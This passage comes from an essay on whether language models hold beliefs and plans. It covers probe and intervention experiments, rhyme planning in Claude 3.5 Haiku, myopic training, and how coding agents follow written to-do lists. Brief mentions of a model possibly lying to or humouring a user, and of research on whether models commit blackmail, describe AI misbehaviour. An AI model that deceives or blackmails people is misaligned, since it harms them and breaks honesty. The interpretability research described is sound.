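with $\beta_j$ greater than zero, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The ratio of $\alpha_j$ to $\beta_j$ fixes the belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and the size of $\beta_j$ shows how sharply it switches. To take invented values, $\alpha = 3.47$ and $\beta = 5$ put the switch at about a third. A model with a belief of 0.5 would then say yes 97% of the time, and one with a belief of 0.2 would do so 3% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.69$ and $\beta = 1$ the switch is in the same place, but the figures are 67% and 33%, and knowing the belief helps much less in predicting the answer.

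The researchers estimated $z$ from some of a model's answers and predicted the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Those models' answers also varied with the framing, and they often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to say yes to an equivalent question. These effects were largely absent in the most capable models. For those models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

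So instability, measured this way, shrinks as models improve. The test covers only single decisions about yes-or-no facts, and Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models believe anything. The sceptic can point to a kidney-risk calculator, which would pass perfectly just by working out one number and comparing it with a threshold. An interpretationist can reply that the calculator has a very thin sort of belief, or that one number shared across bets, costs and plain questions counts for more in a system that nobody built to have it.

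In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times without committing to a probability, then drew five separate probability answers from each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. The weights and the question were the same throughout, so this half came from the written text. But answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions that followed another, which the text alone doesn't explain. If these models have beliefs at all, each belief comes partly from the weights and the question and partly from the reasoning.

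### Newell's knowledge level

In his 1980 address, Newell proposed that beliefs belong to another level directly above the symbol level, with knowledge as its medium. To describe a system at this level, we attribute knowledge and goals to it and predict that it will do whatever its knowledge indicates will help it reach those goals. Newell called the assumption behind this prediction the principle of rationality.

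One of his examples shows the difference between knowledge and how it is represented. Two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to cover the rest with dominoes that each cover two squares. Trying every arrangement is impractical. But the missing squares have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one of each, so the task is impossible. A perfectly rational agent that knew the rules would know this however it represented the board. The difference in difficulty between searching and counting belongs to the symbol level.

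This has a lot in common with interpretationism, but for Newell levels are real, and each must be built from the one below. If the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment really have a knowledge level, then on Newell's account something beneath it must encode the knowledge in symbols. He doesn't say that these symbols must be easy to find. He noted that a representation can be described entirely by the processes that read and write it, so that the data structure becomes "a mythical story we tell ourselves". The failure of the early truth probes would not have worried him much, since a network could know a fact without storing a simple label for it.

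### When the text and the probe disagree

The accounts differ most clearly when the generated text conflicts with what a probe finds in the activations. Suppose a user writes to a travel agent program, "According to the encyclopedia, the capital of France is New York. Book me a hotel in the capital." The model writes "The capital of France is New York" in its reasoning, and the scaffold saves the line to the agent's notes. A truth probe that reads the activations at the end of that line returns "false". The agent then books a hotel.

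| Account of belief | The agent books New York | The agent books Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that guide the agent | It believes the capital is New York | The saved line has no effect, so it isn't a belief |
| Internal representations that meet the four standards | It believes the capital is not New York, if the probe is sound | The same, with better evidence |
| Interpretation of behaviour | It depends on what else the agent does | It believes the capital is Paris |
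| Newell's knowledge level | Two combinations of knowledge and goals fit equally well | It knows the capital is Paris |

The accounts nearly agree about the Paris booking, but the New York booking is more difficult. On the first account, we can check whether the saved line was guiding the agent by changing the line to "Paris" and running the agent again. If the agent then books a hotel in Paris, the line was guiding it.

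A researcher who looks for beliefs in the activations may want to say that the model is lying, or humouring the user, but they should first check what the probe has learned. It may detect what most people believe rather than what the model is relying on, and the two will differ in cases like this one, where a user has supplied a false premise. The researcher could push the tag to "true" and see what changes. But an unchanged booking wouldn't show that the tag plays no part in the model's behaviour, because a model that was only following the user's wording would book New York whatever it believed.

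An interpretationist would ask the agent further questions, such as which currency the traveller will need and how long the train from London takes. If the agent answers euros and a little over two hours, it is best understood as believing that the capital is Paris and going along with the user about the hotel. If it answers dollars and says that there is no train, it believes that the capital is New York, at least in this conversation. Smolin and Wilder's finding about shared reasoning supports that qualification, since an agent running on the same weights in another conversation may not have this belief.

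On Newell's account, the New York booking fits an agent that knows the capital is Paris and aims to do as the user says. It fits equally well an agent that takes New York to be the capital and aims to find a hotel there. More behaviour might decide between them, or it might fit no combination of knowledge and goals, for example if the agent books New York, asks for payment in euros and recommends a walk by the Seine. Crediting the agent with both claims about the capital wouldn't help, because under the principle of rationality it would then have reason to choose both cities. The explanation would have to come from a lower level, perhaps that the saved line reaches the booking tool while the rest of the answer comes from what the network learned in training.

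To find out which of these is right for a particular agent, researchers can edit the line and the tag separately and watch several kinds of behaviour each time. If editing the line changes the hotel and editing the tag changes the currency, the agent has two states that each control part of its behaviour, rather than a single belief about the capital of France.

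## Which level holds the plans?

Before the travel agent program books a hotel, it may write "compare prices, check the reviews, book" in its notes. The list is a plan only if it does more than help a reader predict what the program will do next, since an accurate forecast would do that too.

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman described how intending to do something differs from merely expecting to do it. Someone who intends to fly to Boston on Friday expects to be there, but her intention also controls what she does. She treats the matter as settled instead of deciding again every morning, although a cancelled flight would give her a reason to reconsider. She works out how to get to the airport and turns down a dinner at home on Friday evening. By this standard, a plan must exist before the act, last until then, control the act, and change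 when there is a reason to.

Much of what researchers can read in a network is not a plan. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but continuing the series takes no planning. They therefore set two conditions for planning. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning). The representation must also shape the words in between so that they lead up to the later word (backward planning).

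### Rhymes chosen in advance

Rhyming couplets are a good test of planning, because the last word of a line limits what can come before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised the second line and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

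To find out, the researchers trained a second network to approximate Claude's internal processing with 30 million features, many of which correspond to something a person can name. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" in Claude itself, the middle of the line changed to words that led up to "habit". They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

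They then added "rabbit" or "green" to 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, Claude had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is strong evidence of control, since the whole line changed and Claude even gave up the rhyme. The intervention is also blunt. In a poem about a bot named Claude, it produced the line "who tried to be helpful and green", which ends with "green" for no apparent reason.

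The internal plan lasts as long as the line, because later passes can use the activations at the line break. But "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at that point, so Claude had candidate words rather than an intention in Bratman's sense, which would settle on one. The experiments also don't show Claude dropping a planned word because the line has made it unsuitable. And the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan.

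### Preparation or useful overlap

Researchers earlier disagreed about whether language models prepare for future tokens at all. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) contrasted two explanations for why activations help to predict later text. Under pre-caching, the network computes things that only later positions need. Under breadcrumbs, the network computes what it needs for the next token, and the results happen to be useful later. For example, working out that "bat" means the sports equipment helps with both the next word and the rest of the story.

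Ordinary training can produce pre-caching, because an error at a later token also adjusts what the network computes at earlier ones. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as used at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the error at position $j$, training follows the sum

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \geq i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

Wu and colleagues kept only the terms in which $j = i$, so training optimized each position only for its own prediction. They called this myopic training.

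In an artificial task designed to reward preparation, the myopic networks did little better than one that always answers zero, while ordinary networks made almost no errors. Ordinary text gave a different result. A small GPT-2 model reached an average error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier tokens. The myopic model therefore kept

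$$\frac{5.33 - 3.40}{5.33 - 3.28} \approx 94\%$$

of the benefit of seeing the context. For small models this favours breadcrumbs, but the gap grew with size in tests on models of up to 2.8 billion weights.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) revisited the question in Gemma 2. Features that existed mainly to help predict later tokens contributed less to predictions up to five tokens ahead than features that helped predict the next token. The paper presents this as strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

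So a probe's ability to predict upcoming words from activations is poor evidence of planning. That objection doesn't apply to the rhyme experiments, because changing the activations changed the line. Both results can be true, since preparing a rhyme may matter a great deal in a couplet and hardly affect the average error over millions of ordinary sentences.

### How far the internal plans reach

The shortest plans span a word or two. To write that someone who handles financial records is an accountant, a model must represent "accountant" in some form before it can choose "an" over "a". Hanna and Ameisen tested this on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

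The same models seldom planned a whole line of verse. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time, but it used a different method from Claude's. Near the end of the second line, it retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced that sound with another, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so the models showed forward planning without backward planning.

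Results from other experiments on open models differ on how common such planning is. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme at the line break in models from three families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that adding a vector changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it across 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The methods may explain part of the disagreement, since adding a vector can give a model a plan it would not have formed on its own.

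*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict upcoming tokens from a model's activations as it wrote a chain of thought. The correct token was among the top five guesses more than half the time, but only for the next two tokens. Predictions reached further when the reasoning followed a regular pattern, but the early activations did not contain a precise plan for the whole chain. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that the range depends on the task. It was short in models that had learned to follow a grammar and longer in models that had learned to find paths. Neither result shows that the model uses the information researchers could read from its activations.

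### Agents that follow written lists

Coding agents often keep their plans in an explicit list. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) prints the instructions for one such list. For any task of about three or more steps, the model must write the list before doing anything else. It must mark exactly one item as in progress and resend the complete list whenever something changes. The scaffold shows the model the current list before every turn, so the list persists and the model can revise it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the list controls what the agent does.

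Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 attempts by coding agents to fix real software bugs in *From Plan to Action*. The usual plan told the agent to navigate to the relevant files, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. The researchers ran four models with this plan, without it and with six altered versions. The table gives the main results on their larger set of problems.

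| Change to the plan | What the agents did | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Removed entirely | Devstral-small mostly kept to the usual order; the DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched | Fewer for all four models, especially DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduction left out | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced the bug anyway | Fewer for all four |
| Validation left out | DeepSeek-V3 changed little, since it tended to skip this step anyway | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
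| Patch placed before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 often obeyed; Devstral-small still reproduced first | Little change for DeepSeek-V3, moderately fewer for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
| Repeated every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 kept closer to the plan; the others changed little | More across the models |

Liu and colleagues also scored how closely each agent followed its plan. An agent that navigates, patches and submits covers two of the four phases (0.5), has two of four in the right order (0.5) and does nothing outside the plan (1). The overall score is the geometric mean, $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.63$. A high score did not always mean better work. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which looks like a sensible adjustment.

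Agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan, and repeating the plan helped them. Both results are hard to explain if the agents ignored the text. But the plan was only part of what guided them, since some models carried out steps that nobody had asked for, which Liu and colleagues attribute to workflows learned in training. Some drops in success also don't reflect planning. In hundreds of runs with altered plans, DeepSeek-R1 produced tool calls in the wrong format and never got far enough to follow a plan.

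These habits make it risky to judge a plan's influence by deleting it. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents tasks that let them look up two records in either order, with a plan that put one record first. In the customer-service tasks for a shop, GPT-5.6 Luna started with record A 91% of the time when the plan put A first and 85% of the time without a plan. Deleting the plan therefore made little difference, but when the plan put record B first, the model started with A less than 1% of the time.

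The habit was fragile. In a separate test, reversing the order of the records cut the same model's preference for A when it had no plan from 97% to zero, while a plan fully controlled the choice in either order. But controlling the next action did not guarantee a better outcome. Across complete tasks, success rates with a plan ranged from 19 points below to 8 points above those without one, and the differences in the customer-service tasks could have been due to chance.

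In both sets of experiments, the agent received its plan from someone else. An agent that writes its own plan may still depart from it, a mismatch that *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap".

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, examined how long an agent's own plan affects its activations. They had Llama-3.1-70B write a plan for a household task in a text-based world, then replayed the same actions with and without the messages in which it had written the plan. The gap between the two sets of activations, on a scale where 0 means they point the same way, was 0.453 just before the first action and 0.110 before the second. But in Qwen3-32B, the gap grew over time. A small gap also doesn't mean that the model has dropped its plan, because both versions included its comments on the first action, which may repeat parts of the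 plan.

In a separate test, Mehta and Datta deleted most of the older messages, and success fell from 56.7% to 22.0%. When they kept the plan and deleted the rest, success was 20.7%. They caution that the records of this test are incomplete, but the result is plausible, because an agent that plans to heat a potato also needs to know where it put the potato.

### Changing the list halfway

Suppose a coding agent has the to-do list "reproduce the bug, fix it, run the tests", and the bug is that a calendar gives the wrong weekday after 29 February. The agent reproduces the bug with a failing test and marks the first item as done. Before the next turn, someone changes the stored list without telling the model, and the scaffold builds the next prompt from the new version.

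The obvious change is to delete "run the tests" from the list. If the agent then fixes the calendar and stops, the list was controlling that step. If it runs the tests anyway, it may be following a habit from training, as Devstral-small did when it reproduced bugs without being told to. Even then, a list with different contents might have controlled the agent.

Replacing the last item with "run only the payroll tests" is more informative. A calendar bug gives the agent no reason to run payroll tests, and training is unlikely to have made running them a habit. If the agent runs them, it must have taken the instruction from the list.

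If someone marks "reproduce the bug" as unfinished again, an agent that simply obeys the list will write a second failing test. An agent that compares the list with its history will instead find the first test, mark the item as done and move on to the fix. This second agent revises its plan for a reason, which is the requirement that the experiments on written plans test least.

All three changes leave the rest of the token stream as it was. The agent may already have written "I'll fix the function and then run the tests" in its reasoning, and that sentence can still guide it. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a case of this kind, in which agents had to work out whether a file was locked before deciding whether to move it. The researchers changed the file's status in the agent's finished reasoning but left the conclusions that followed. Across 72 pairs of cases with two small Qwen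 models, the change affected whether the agent moved the file in only one pair. In one example, the edited reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still concluded that report.txt was the only unlocked file, and the agent acted on report.txt. This fits the idea that the action followed the written conclusion, though a single example can't establish it.

An edit can also fail because the new text looks out of place. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that sentences researchers wrote into a model's reasoning had little effect on whether it later committed blackmail or reported wrongdoing. The effects were much larger when the researchers resampled that part of the reasoning, so that the model generated the new sentences itself. An agent that ignores the payroll item may therefore be treating it as a mistake. In a fairer test, the model would rewrite its own list many times, and researchers would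 compare what it does after each version.

### Short plans inside, long plans in writing?

These results suggest that short-range plans are in the activations and long-range plans are in the text. The best evidence for internal plans concerns a phrase or a line of verse, whereas a written task list can guide an agent through hundreds of actions. One reason to expect this division is that an internal plan may disappear when the scaffold condenses the passage it depended on, while a task list survives if the scaffold saves it and shows it to the model again.

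But the evidence that models plan only a short way ahead comes mostly from small models and short tasks. A couplet gives a model no reason to plan beyond the next line, and larger Qwen models planned more than smaller ones. These tests can't show how far ahead the largest current models plan internally.

The division also leaves out the weights. Without a written plan, Devstral-small still tended to navigate, reproduce, patch and validate in that order, over many separate forward passes. It learned this routine in training rather than adopting it for this bug, so by Bratman's standard the routine is closer to a habit than a plan. But it can still organise a long task, and an observer could easily mistake it for a plan.

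Even a written plan needs both levels, because a saved line such as "run the tests" has no effect until a forward pass processes it. Dividing plans by what they have to survive is therefore more accurate than dividing them by how far ahead they reach. A plan needs to be in writing if it must outlast a condensed history, pass to a different model or be open to correction by a person, but not if it only has to last while the text it depends on remains in the context.

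Latent reasoning would weaken the link between long-range plans and text, because a model could keep a plan for a whole task in vectors like Coconut's without writing it down. Nobody has yet shown a model doing this, and researchers have mostly tested latent chains on mathematics and logic problems, not in agents with lists to follow.

If such a model did keep its plan in vectors, nobody could delete "run the tests" by editing a line. Researchers would have to replace the vectors with those from another task and see whether the agent's actions changed, as Brauer and colleagues did with the vectors at the dots. The agent might still write a task list, because other models and people can't read its vectors. But if swapping the vectors changed what the agent did and editing the list didn't, the list would only be a report of the plan.
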